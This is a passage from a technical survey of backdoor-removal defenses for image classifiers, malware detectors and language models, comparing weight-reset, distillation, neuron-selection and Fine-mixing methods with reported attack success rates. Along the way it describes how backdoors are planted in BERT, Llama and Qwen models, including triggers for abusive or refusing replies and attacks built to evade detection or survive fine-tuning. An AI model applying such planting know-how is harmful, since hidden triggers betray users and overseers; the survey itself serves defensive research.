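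These results show that blocking one direction per layer stops most of the triggered behavior, but they give less guidance on which layers to reset. On the Gemma insult backdoor with a word as the trigger, editing layers 1 to 22 worked as well as editing layers 12 to 34, so the test doesn't locate the backdoor in one part of the network. When Kim and colleagues translated the backdoor directions into words, the result was mostly the attacker's output, such as "stupid" or "KEY", along with fragments of the trigger. The edit may therefore block the route to that output while earlier layers still detect the trigger.

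### Removing one backdoor out of eight

If backdoors share parts of a network, removing one should weaken others. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted eight backdoors in each Qwen and Llama model, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to uppercase or lowercase, and two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original training, so they received only the other six.

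The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, starting from the same poisoned model. They trained it for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger for the backdoor being removed and kept the original text after it, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same procedure without any triggers and left the backdoors working after about 84 million tokens. This is further evidence that clean training alone does little to remove backdoors.

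In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor barely affected it. Most such effects ran in both directions, except with the Bob and Alice backdoors. Removing them weakened some others, but they almost always kept working after other kinds of backdoor were removed. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor weakened the French and German ones, even though those had been introduced at a different stage of training.

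To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the output of every attention head and MLP on inputs containing the trigger of interest. They compared these shifts with those from removing that trigger's own backdoor and added up the differences to get a distance. If the backdoor's own removal shifted three modules by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and another removal shifted them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. Smaller distances went with lower ASRs. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly, was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model.

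This correlation doesn't prove that the backdoors share modules. If two removals both stop a trigger from working, both models continue the text normally, so their activations on that trigger should look alike regardless of how each removal worked. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that push a module equally far in opposite directions count as identical. The triggers were also similar, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the models to ignore any odd three-word sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Bob and Alice triggers had the same form and mostly survived.

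### Image models

There is less evidence from image models. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, reset a fixed share of the weights in one part of it at a time, and plotted the features before any retraining. Resetting early layers mixed up the clean classes but left the trigger tied to the target label. Resetting later layers kept the clean classes apart and in one case partly broke up the cluster of triggered images. But the later layers contain far more weights, so resetting the same share of them changes much more of the network.

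Pang and colleagues also write that the layers involved vary with the architecture and the dataset, but they cite a study of backdoored BERT models and did not measure this themselves. All their experiments used ResNet-18, and the same layer-wise reset ratios worked on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. FST's failure on VGG19 is better evidence that the architecture matters, but the claim about datasets is still mostly an assumption.

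### Choosing which layers to reset

These tests all need triggered inputs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot run them. Published findings can only narrow the choice of layers to reset. Restoring a language model's word embeddings is unlikely to be enough, since backdoors survived that in both BERT studies. Early layers are a plausible target, but changing them can damage the model's capabilities. Disabling layer 1 made GPT-2 incoherent, and extending NEEDLE's edits from layers 12–34 to all 34 layers of Gemma raised the loss of capability from 0.21% to 4.05%. If a trusted earlier version of the model exists, copying early layers from it should do less damage than setting them to random values.

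The defender could also plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and try different resets on that copy. Bouger and colleagues' results suggest using several test backdoors with different behaviors, because a change that removes the French backdoor may not remove the Bob one. The attacker may still have put the real backdoor somewhere other than where the test backdoors sit, so spreading the reset across many layers is safer than relying on one.

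## Resetting selected layers or neurons

A defender who resets only part of a network has to choose which weights to reset, what values to give them and how to restore clean accuracy afterward. Pang and colleagues reset a random share of the weights in every layer. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the network to fail on clean images, then set the weights that changed most to zero. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) used a similar test to pick out neurons in the output layer for their method, ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"). This Min is not the Min who designed FST. PBP, the malware defense of Nguyen and colleagues, adds noise to the weights and then retrains selected neurons differently from the rest.

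| Method | What it resets | New values | How it restores accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | A random share of each layer | Random | Imitating the poisoned model on unlabeled images |
| Lin and colleagues | Weights that move most as clean loss rises | Zero | Fine-tuning with a penalty on large gradients |
| ULRL | Output neurons that move abnormally as clean loss rises | Random | Fine-tuning with a penalty on similarity to the old weights |
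| PBP | All weights | Old value plus noise | Fine-tuning that reverses some updates to selected neurons |

### Imitating the poisoned model

Pang and colleagues treat the poisoned network as a teacher and train a second network, the student, to give the same outputs. This technique is known as knowledge distillation. The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some weights replaced. For each layer l, the defender draws a mask m_l, an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the layer's weights. A share δ_l of its entries are ones. The student's starting weights are

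W_l = (1 − m_l) ⊙ W_l,teacher + m_l ⊙ W_l,random

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If four teacher weights are (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1), the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the random value in the second position is 0.05, the student starts with (0.8, 0.05, 0.5, 0.1).

On ResNet-18, δ_l rises from 1% in the first layer to 27% in the last two blocks of layers, and is 10% in the output layer. This resets about a fifth of the whole network, because the last blocks hold most of its weights. The student then trains on clean images to minimize

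E[D_KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)]

where p is a network's list of class probabilities and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The teacher's probabilities take the place of labels, so the defender's images need none.

A student can imitate a poisoned teacher on clean images without learning the backdoor, because those images don't activate it and the teacher's outputs on them are the same or nearly the same as a clean network's. For the same reason, distillation doesn't directly remove a backdoor the student already has. A student that started as an exact copy of the teacher would have zero loss and zero gradient, so it would keep the backdoor. Resetting weights to random values has to break the link between the trigger and the target label, and distillation then rebuilds the computation that clean images use.

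With 2,500 unlabeled images, the distillation method lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.18% to 3.74%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. These figures are averages over 14 poisoned models per attack. Plain fine-tuning on the same number of labeled images left an average ASR of 21.31%. About three-quarters of that came from the label-consistent attack, which still succeeded 97.14% of the time after fine-tuning but only 1.81% of the time after distillation. On GTSRB, the average ASR was 0.54% after distillation and 54.87% after fine-tuning.

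Pang and colleagues also tested where to reset weights, keeping the total at about 20% of them. The figures are CIFAR-10 averages in percent.

| Share of weights reset | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in every layer | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| Larger in early layers | 2.11 | 86.30 |
| Larger in later layers | 3.74 | 91.59 |

Resetting more of the early layers lowered accuracy by five points, which is good evidence for leaving them mostly intact. It also gave the lowest ASR, although the feature plots had suggested that early-layer resets leave the trigger tied to the target label. The evidence for concentrating resets in later layers, rather than spreading them evenly, is much weaker. Concentrating them improved average accuracy and average ASR by only about 0.2 points or less, and it raised WaNet's ASR from 7.35% to 9.86%.

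Distillation can copy the backdoor when the defender's images resemble triggered ones. When Pang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet, Blended, whose trigger here was random noise, still succeeded 61.75% of the time. With traffic signs instead, WaNet succeeded 83.89% of the time. They suspect that some substitute images contain noise or shapes similar to the triggers, in which case the student would learn the backdoor from the teacher's outputs on those images. Adding more Tiny-ImageNet images raised the success rates of Blended, SIG and WaNet, which fits that explanation.

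The student may have learned a little of the WaNet backdoor from the teacher's outputs, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Doubling the tuning set raised the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 9.86% to 16.67%. Training the student on only the teacher's top class, instead of all its probabilities, lowered the ASR to 3.16%.

### Finding suspicious weights by raising the clean loss

Pang and colleagues choose weights at random within each layer. Lin and colleagues' method and ULRL are meant to find the weights that the backdoor uses. Both methods raise the network's loss on clean images by gradient ascent until accuracy collapses, record how far each weight moved, and then restore the poisoned model. Both papers call this procedure unlearning, but here it is only used to choose weights.

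Gradient ascent on clean images may reveal a backdoor because a backdoored network already has an easy way to produce wrong answers. If training makes clean images activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, the network assigns those images to the target label and the loss rises quickly. However, gradient ascent uses the same gradient as fine-tuning with the sign reversed, so a weight with zero gradient on clean images doesn't move at first.

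Lin and colleagues found some evidence for this in the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18. Raising the loss on clean images increased the neurons' activity on triggered images and changed their activity on clean images only slightly. They also raised the loss on triggered images, which requires the trigger, and found that the same neurons tended to have the largest weight changes in both tests.

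### Setting the most changed weights to zero

Lin and colleagues score a neuron by adding up the changes in its incoming weights:

score = Σᵢ |wᵢ,after − wᵢ,before|

If a neuron's three weights change by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the neuron scores 0.6. The defender takes the 15% of neurons with the highest scores, pools their weights and, in the restored model, zeroes the 70% that changed most.

Pooling the weights reduces clean accuracy less than treating each neuron separately. The researchers zeroed more and more of the network until the attack success rate was at most 0.05%, then measured accuracy before any repair. Averaged over four attacks, accuracy was 82.3% with pooling, 74.2% when they zeroed every weight of the chosen neurons, and 71.6% when they zeroed the most changed 70% of weights within each neuron.

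The defender then fine-tunes on clean data with the loss

L + λ‖∇L‖

where L is the clean loss and ‖∇L‖ is the length of its gradient. Lin and colleagues chose this penalty because gradients were larger in backdoored networks than in clean ones during an epoch of raising the clean loss. Computing the penalty's exact gradient is expensive, so they approximate the gradient of the whole loss as

(1 − α)∇L(θ) + α∇L(θ + r∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖), with α = λ/r

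This update mixes the ordinary gradient with the gradient at a point a short distance r away, in the direction that increases the loss. At α = 1 it becomes a form of sharpness-aware minimization. Lin and colleagues use α = 0.7.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning and a 5% tuning set, show how much each stage contributes. All figures are ASR in percent.

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning only | Zeroing only | Zeroing, then plain fine-tuning | Zeroing, then gradient penalty |
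|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.48 | 0.00 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| Blended | 96.11 | 0.00 | 6.39 | 2.61 |
| LF | 78.44 | 0.00 | 5.57 | 2.64 |
| SSBA | 74.79 | 0.00 | 7.60 | 1.66 |

Most of the improvement comes from zeroing. With Blended, for example, ASR was 96.11% after fine-tuning the original weights, but 6.39% when the same kind of fine-tuning followed zeroing. Clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 83% after zeroing and recovered to about 91% with either kind of fine-tuning.

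The rise from zero during fine-tuning suggests that clean data can restore part of a backdoor, though ordinary classification errors account for some of the rise. A clean ten-class network that misclassifies 9% of images, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, would assign about 1% of images to the target label. The values between 5% and 8% are well above that, while those after the gradient penalty are close to it.

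Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method reduced average ASR from 97.29% to 2.18%. Average accuracy rose slightly, but the undertrained benchmark models and SIG again inflate that average. On the other five attacks, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points.

### Resetting flagged output neurons

ULRL examines only the output layer, where each neuron produces the score for one class, so in effect it searches for the attacker's target label. It flags neurons using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. If six neurons change by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20, the median change is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so the neuron that changed by 20 is 18 deviations from the median.

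Min, Pham and Sun work through an example in which an attacker has planted a Blended backdoor, with class 0 as the target, in a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Before the defense, the model's clean accuracy is 93.47% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 99.92%.

1. Raise the loss on the clean tuning set until accuracy on it drops below 20%. After one epoch it is 89.8%, and after two it is 46.6%.
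2. Compare the output weights with their original values. Neurons 0 and 6 score 23.20 and 12.43, above the threshold of 3.5.
3. Restore the poisoned model.
4. Give the two neurons random weights by He initialization, which scales random values to the number of inputs, and set their biases to zero. With 512 weights and a bias per neuron, this changes 1,026 numbers.
5. Retrain the whole network on clean data with an added penalty on the flagged neurons.

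The attack success rate (ASR) falls to 28.09% in the early epochs of retraining. By the eighth epoch it is 0.49%, with accuracy at 90.43%, and neither changes much afterward. The main results table lists a similar ASR of 0.54% but a smaller accuracy loss, 1.64 points instead of about three.

The test found neuron 0, which belongs to the target class. Min, Pham and Sun think neuron 6 also took part in the backdoor, but it may be a false alarm, since the attack sends images of every class, not just class 6 (frogs), to class 0. A false alarm would do little harm here, because the network can relearn one class during retraining.

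The penalty added in step 5 is

α Σᵢ (wᵢ · wᵢ,ori) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wᵢ,ori‖)

where i runs over the flagged neurons. Each term is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's new and original weights. It falls from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the earlier vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the new weights to (8, 6) would double FST's inner product but leave the cosine at 0.96, so ULRL doesn't need FST's constraint on length.

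### ULRL compared with Feature Shift Tuning

Min, Pham and Sun compared the two methods using only 1% of the training data for tuning. The averages below exclude their Blind attack because it had ruined some of the networks before any defense was applied. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.04%, so repairing the network counted as a gain of more than 50 points. All results are for PreAct-ResNet18, with ASR in percent and accuracy changes in percentage points.

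| Dataset | ASR, FST | ASR, ULRL | Accuracy change, FST | Accuracy change, ULRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| GTSRB | 8.4 | 0.0 | −9.1 | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −21.7 | −0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.5 | 0.0 | −32.7 | −1.7 |

The accuracy gap on the last two datasets arises because the defender has only about five images per class, and FST resets the output weights of every class, while ULRL keeps those it has not flagged. ULRL's designers also chose its settings for each dataset, which gave it an advantage.

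The cosine penalty contributed almost nothing outside CIFAR-10. On the other three datasets, α and the learning rate were both 0.001. A reset neuron starts with a weight vector of length about 0.8, and at those settings the penalty moves it by roughly a millionth per step, or ten times that with momentum. Resetting the flagged neurons and fine-tuning the network must therefore account for nearly all of the method's effect on those datasets.

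An ASR of exactly zero is also suspicious on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A clean network that misclassifies a third of CIFAR-100 images should mistakenly assign about 0.3% of all images to any given class. ULRL may have left networks that rarely predict the target label for any image. Getting every image of one class wrong would lower average accuracy by only one point on CIFAR-100 and half a point on Tiny-ImageNet, so it would be hard to notice. Accuracy on clean images of the target class would show whether this happened.

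Like FST, ULRL was less reliable on VGG19. On CIFAR-10, it left an average ASR of 12.66%, including 36.93% for SSBA, though FST left 46.18%. On GTSRB, FST reduced every attack's ASR to zero but lost almost 14 points of accuracy, while ULRL left Blended at 34.21% and SSBA at 40.20%. Min, Pham and Sun report that a higher learning rate removes the remaining VGG19 backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

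### Adding noise and holding selected neurons back

PBP starts from the observation that fine-tuning on clean data often returns a malware classifier to the backdoored function, even after a reset. Resetting some weights leaves many others that still fit that function, and fine-tuning may lower the clean loss fastest by relearning values for the reset weights that work with the others.

To find neurons to hold back, the defender trains a new, randomly initialized network on clean data. Its loss is the usual classification loss plus α times an alignment term:

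Σ_l (‖μ_l,old − μ_l,new‖ + ‖σ²_l,old − σ²_l,new‖)

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the means and variances of the neurons' outputs in layer l, and "old" refers to the poisoned model. The term pushes the new network to reproduce the old one's internal activity. In each layer, the defender adds the neurons with the largest gradients during this training to the mask, on the theory that they are important for rebuilding the backdoor.

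The defender then discards the new network, adds random noise to every weight of the poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data. Some steps are ordinary gradient descent. In the others, the defender reverses the sign of the update for masked neurons:

θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∇L

where η is the learning rate and m is −1 for masked neurons and 1 elsewhere. With η = 0.1 and a gradient of 2, an ordinary step lowers a weight by 0.2 and a reversed step raises it by 0.2. If the two kinds of step alternate and the gradient changes little between them, as it would in a flat region, a masked weight stays near its noisy starting value while the rest of the network adapts around it. The effect would then resemble FE-tuning, with frozen neurons throughout the network instead of only in the output layer.

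It is unclear how well the mask finds the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the poisoned model's recorded activity includes traces of triggered samples, but at a 0.5% poisoning rate those samples contribute only a small part of that activity. Their formula also computes both sets of statistics from the defender's data, which contain no triggers.

The noise may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues call it small, but recommend a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1. Weights in layers with thousands of inputs usually start with magnitudes of a few hundredths or less. Unless the implementation scales the noise down, it would overwhelm most of what the classifier had learned, making PBP closer to a full reset than a selective one. In their tests, raising the noise level lowered both ASR and clean accuracy.

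PBP did much better than FST on most of the malware attacks when the defender had clean data equal to 10% of the training set.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR, FST | ASR, PBP | Accuracy before | Accuracy, PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.61 | 17.83 | 99.01 | 96.57 |
| EMBER | 1% | 99.59 | 15.44 | 98.94 | 96.52 |
| EMBER | 2% | 99.66 | 17.83 | 98.98 | 96.57 |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.76 | 17.58 | 98.99 | 96.41 |
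| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 81.12 | 3.83 | 98.53 | 96.76 |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 98.76 | 13.26 | 98.56 | 96.88 |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 0.01 | 4.73 | 98.58 | 96.64 |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 1.90 | 0.89 | 98.59 | 96.86 |

On EMBER, PBP pushed ASR far below the roughly 70% of an unpoisoned network, so removing the backdoor cannot explain the whole drop. PBP got ASR that low by making the classifier more likely to label programs malicious, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge causes more false alarms. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, which more than tripled the error rate, from about 1% to 3.5%.

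Another 20 epochs of ordinary training on the same clean data recovered between 0.7 and 1.4 points of accuracy on AndroZoo. The backdoor mostly didn't return, as ASR fell further at three of the four poisoning rates and rose only from 3.83% to 5.73% at the lowest rate. Drift toward the backdoored function is therefore common but not inevitable, and may depend on how much of the old solution remains after the reset.

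### Data, accuracy and missed neurons

Lin and colleagues used some of the same poisoned CIFAR-10 models as the D3 experiments, as did Min, Pham and Sun. The table averages results for BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA, none of which has inflated accuracy gains.

| Method | Clean images | ASR (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing with gradient penalty | 2,500 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| ULRL | 500 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
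| D3 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

ULRL did well with a fifth of the data. But D3, which doesn't try to find backdoor neurons, had the lowest ASR and lost the least accuracy. Each group ran its own method, so small differences mean little, but these results give no evidence that selecting neurons works better.

With only 1% of the AndroZoo training set, PBP still kept ASR at or below 4% at every poisoning rate. At 0.5% poisoning, however, the model's accuracy fell to 91.29%, barely better than labeling every app benign.

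Iwahana and colleagues argue that methods which look for backdoor neurons often choose the wrong ones. They compare the choices with trigger-activated change, the average difference in a neuron's output when the trigger is added:

E[h(x + Δ) − h(x)]

where h is the neuron's output. Computing it requires the trigger, so it can check a defense but not guide one. Lin and colleagues used the same measure and found that their scores matched it better than four earlier methods did. Iwahana and colleagues consider the match still too limited, and blame such errors for incomplete removal.

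Yet choosing the wrong weights seems to do little harm when many are reset. Lin and colleagues found that ASR stayed very low for BadNets and Blended as they varied the share of selected neurons from 1% to 90%. Pang and colleagues reached an average ASR of 3.87% by resetting a random fifth of the weights. Careful selection may therefore matter more for keeping accuracy than for removing the backdoor. Researchers could test this by resetting selected neurons in one network and the same number of random neurons in another, then retraining both in the same way.

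Missing the target label is likely to be more serious for ULRL, because it resets so little. If it flags the wrong class, the target label's output weights keep their old values and the defense is close to plain fine-tuning, which barely affects backdoors like Blended. With 50 or 100 clean images, ULRL failed to reduce ASR enough against LF, WaNet, SSBA and the input-aware attack. Min, Pham and Sun suspect that this is too few images to identify the right neuron reliably. An attack with many target labels might cause the same problem, since median absolute deviation flags only neurons that differ from the majority. The defender may not notice the mistake, because clean accuracy can recover no matter which neurons the method resets.

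## Language models and the cost of resets at scale

ULRL repaired a CIFAR-10 network by resetting 1,026 parameters and relearning them from 500 images. Large language models also end in a linear output layer, but a random reset there would leave the defender far more to relearn. Most work on language models therefore returns weights to the values of a trusted earlier model or merges the suspect model with another one.

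### Why the image recipe doesn't carry over

A language model's output layer has one row of weights for every token it can produce. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Bouger and colleagues poisoned, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and features of width 4,096. Its output layer therefore has about 525 million weights, or about 6.5% of the model. The output layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the network.

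With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the loss after a random reset starts near ln 128,256, or about 11.8, compared with 2.3 for ten classes. Relearning the output rows is a bigger problem, because in the earlier gradient formula the weights w_c move toward an input's features only when c is the correct answer. A tuning set of 128 instructions with at most 1,024 tokens each has at most 131,072 positions, barely one per vocabulary token, and common words fill most of them. The rows for absent tokens would stay close to random, so the model would lose the ability to predict those tokens. Defenders of image classifiers rarely face this problem, since even 50 CIFAR-10 images can cover all ten classes.

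A backdoor in a text generator also has no single target class. ULRL looks for one abnormal output neuron, but a backdoor that switches the output to French raises the scores of thousands of tokens. Even a fixed output such as "MY NAME IS BOB" consists of words that the model must produce in normal text. The argument for FST is weaker here too, because traces of the triggered features would be spread over the rows for every token in the attacker's text.

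Some models use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the output layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, this matrix has about 263 million weights, roughly a fifth of the model. Resetting it to reset the output layer would also erase the vectors that represent the input words. The defender could avoid this by giving the output layer its own copy and resetting only that copy, which would add another 263 million weights.

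A random reset also rules out retraining with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing a weight matrix W and training a small correction BA. B and A are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension r, called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. But the difference between a random output layer and a useful one generally has rank 4,096, so a rank-8 correction cannot repair the layer, and the defender would have to train all of it.

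These are predictions. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of randomly resetting layers in a backdoored language model with billions of parameters.

### Memory for a reference copy

FST and D3 use the original weights at every training step, so the defender has to store a copy of the original value of each weight the penalty applies to. The table assumes two bytes per weight.

| Stored weights | Number | Memory |
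|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 output layer, CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 10 KB |
| Llama 3.1 8B output layer | 525 million | 1.05 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all linear layers | 7.5 billion | 15 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole model | 8.0 billion | 16 GB |

The extra memory is modest compared with what training already uses. A common setup with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for 8 billion weights. A copy of the output layer adds less than 1% to that, and a copy of the whole model adds about 12.5%.

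D3's default of penalizing all linear layers is a more serious problem. In a transformer, these layers hold almost all the weights, so the default would barely restrict the penalty. The defender would have to choose specific layers with little evidence to guide the choice.

### Returning weights to their pretrained values

Many language models are public pretrained models that someone has fine-tuned for a task. If the backdoor entered during fine-tuning, the public model is a clean source of replacement weights for the layers being reset. Its weights preserve the network's general knowledge of language, which random values would destroy.

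*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for BERT. The defender has downloaded a BERT classifier from an untrusted source, has a small clean tuning set (usually 64 examples) and can get the original BERT from its official repository. The method has three steps.

1. Choose a random share ρ of the weights to keep.
2. Return all the other weights to their pretrained values.
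3. Fine-tune the mixed model on the clean examples.

The first two steps use the same kind of mask as Pang and colleagues' student network, but with pretrained values in place of random ones. With w_pre for the pretrained weights and w_B for the backdoored ones, they give

w_mix = (1 − m) ⊙ w_pre + m ⊙ w_B

where a share ρ of the entries in the mask m are ones. (One sentence in *Fine-mixing* treats ρ as the share taken from the pretrained model, but the definition and the experiments treat it as the share kept.)

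Word embeddings get separate treatment, because 64 sentences contain few rare words and fine-tuning would leave the vectors of the others almost unchanged. The defender gives each word i the score

‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(fᵢ, 20))

where δᵢ is the difference between the word's backdoored and pretrained vectors and fᵢ is its frequency in ordinary text. Common words normally move further during fine-tuning, so dividing by the logarithm makes rare and common words comparable. A word that appears five times in the corpus but whose vector moved by 1.3 scores 1.3 / ln 20, or about 0.43. In one poisoned model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word less than 0.1. The defender returns the 200 highest-scoring words to their pretrained vectors and applies the random mask to the rest of the network.

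#### Choosing how much to keep

A smaller ρ removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the model learned about its task. Against a trigger-word backdoor in a classifier of movie-review sentences, Fine-mixing worked with ρ between about 0.05 and 0.3 and did best near 0.2, which resets about 80% of the weights. At a ρ of about 0.3, mixing alone disabled the backdoor but cut accuracy sharply, and fine-tuning restored the accuracy.

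The researchers chose ρ by raising it from zero until clean accuracy passed a threshold, which for sentiment tasks was roughly two to three points below the accuracy of a normally trained BERT. This search is safer than choosing D3's λ by clean accuracy, because it starts from a model without the backdoor and keeps no more of the suspect weights than it needs to reach the threshold. But it needs a good estimate of accuracy. The researchers used a full validation set, while a defender with only 64 labeled sentences could measure accuracy only in steps of 1.6 points.

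The table shows percentages averaged over seven attacks on each sentiment task. The last column shows the accuracy of a BERT model that the researchers trained from the pretrained weights on the same 64 examples.

| Task | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, Fine-mixing | Accuracy before | Accuracy, Fine-mixing | Accuracy, 64 examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | 100.0 | 16.6 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
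| Full movie reviews | 100.0 | 17.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 69.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 100.0 | 12.0 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 82.6 |

Some of the remaining ASR would be expected even without a backdoor. With two classes, a clean model that misclassifies 10% of inputs would show an ASR of about 10% on any trigger. On full movie reviews, most of the ASR above that level comes from one attack that still succeeded 66% of the time, while the other six averaged 9.9%. As the last column shows, the defender doesn't discard the suspect model because its weights contain task knowledge that 64 examples cannot replace.

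Backdoors were much harder to remove on tasks that compare two sentences. Some survived even when the researchers lowered their accuracy threshold to 80%, about ten points below normal. Against a trigger sentence on a question-answering task, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 86% with 64 examples, 61% with 256 and 22% with 512. The 22% is close to complete removal, because the model's error rate was then about 20%. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the same kind of backdoor still worked 38% of the time with 512 examples. In one hard case with 64 examples, the ASR stayed above 70% at every ρ, so a different ρ would not have helped.

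Keeping the weights that fine-tuning had changed most left a higher average ASR on all three sentiment tasks than keeping random ones, perhaps because it worked only in a narrow range of ρ, from 0.01 to 0.05. This selective method was also easier to attack. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues trained a backdoor with a heavy penalty on changes to the trigger word's vector, so that the embedding score wouldn't reveal it. On movie-review sentences, this backdoor's ASR was 59% after the selective method and 22% after the random one.

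Restoring only the embeddings was not enough either. Combining this step with Fine-Pruning stopped a backdoor that the attacker had planted by manipulating the trigger word's vector, but ordinary trigger words and trigger sentences still worked every time. This agrees with the earlier evidence that BERT backdoors can survive in the layers after the embeddings.

### When the pretrained model is poisoned or missing

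Fine-mixing depends on a clean pretrained checkpoint. If the checkpoint contains the backdoor, each returned weight takes the value the attacker chose. The embedding score fails too, because the trigger word's vector is equally poisoned in both models and δᵢ can be close to zero. The Gaperon models, for example, acquired their French and German backdoors during their original training, so returning a fine-tuned Gaperon model to its pretrained values would preserve both backdoors.

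Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, built an attack called NeuBA for this situation. The attacker continues pretraining a public model and adds a second loss that forces any input containing trigger t to produce a fixed feature vector v_t. The attacker doesn't need to know the eventual task. Any output layer the user later adds will assign v_t to some class, so the same trigger always leads to the same label. That label depends on the output layer's random initial values, so the attacker plants several triggers with very different vectors, hoping that each class will have at least one.

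Using such a model amounts to a large-scale test of FT-init, because the user attaches a random output layer and trains the whole network on clean data, here up to 67,349 examples. For BERT, the ASR was still between 92% and 100% on sentiment, toxicity and spam classification, using the most effective of six triggers for each class. Resetting the output layer cannot remove a backdoor built into the features, and training had little effect on v_t because the clean data contained few or no triggers. With trigger words that did appear in the tuning data, the average ASR on spam classification fell below 20%.

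They then tried resetting BERT's pooler, a linear layer below the output layer. It has about 590,000 weights and produces the features for classification. The table gives the ASR in percent for each target class.

| Task and target class | No defense | Pooler reset | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, positive | 100.0 | 58.0 | 8.7 |
| Sentiment, negative | 93.0 | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| Toxicity, toxic | 99.9 | 26.6 | 9.3 |
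| Toxicity, not toxic | 91.9 | 75.9 | 44.6 |
| Spam, spam | 99.2 | 26.7 | 2.1 |
| Spam, not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The pooler reset changed clean performance by half a point or less, but it did not reliably remove the backdoor. On VGG-16, an image network, the attack success rate stayed between 97.8% and 100% after the last layer was reset, and resetting more layers lowered clean accuracy.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that BERT stores this backdoor mainly in its top layers and VGG-16 does not. Their results only partly support this. Resetting BERT's pooler alone worked better than resetting its last transformer layer, with or without the pooler. If the backdoor were spread over the top layers, resetting both should have removed more of it.

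A clean checkpoint may also be unavailable for innocent reasons. *MBTSAD* (2025) points out that someone may have pruned the model, changed its architecture or distilled it into a smaller one. The public weights then no longer match the suspect model, so the defender cannot copy them back.

### Fine-mixing on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared their own defense with Fine-mixing. They poisoned 20% of a 52,000-instruction dataset and trained Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B on it, so that a trigger caused either abusive replies or refusals. The triggers were the rare word "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. Fine-mixing kept half of the suspect weights, took the rest from a clean model and then trained the mixed model on 128 clean examples. GPT-4o judged the replies to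 218 test instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model and behavior | Trigger | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, abuse | Rare word | 83.5 | 80.3 | 10.1 |
| | Fixed sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 41.3 |
| | Sentence structure | 96.3 | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| | Rewriting style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama2-7B, refusal | Rare word | 87.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 |
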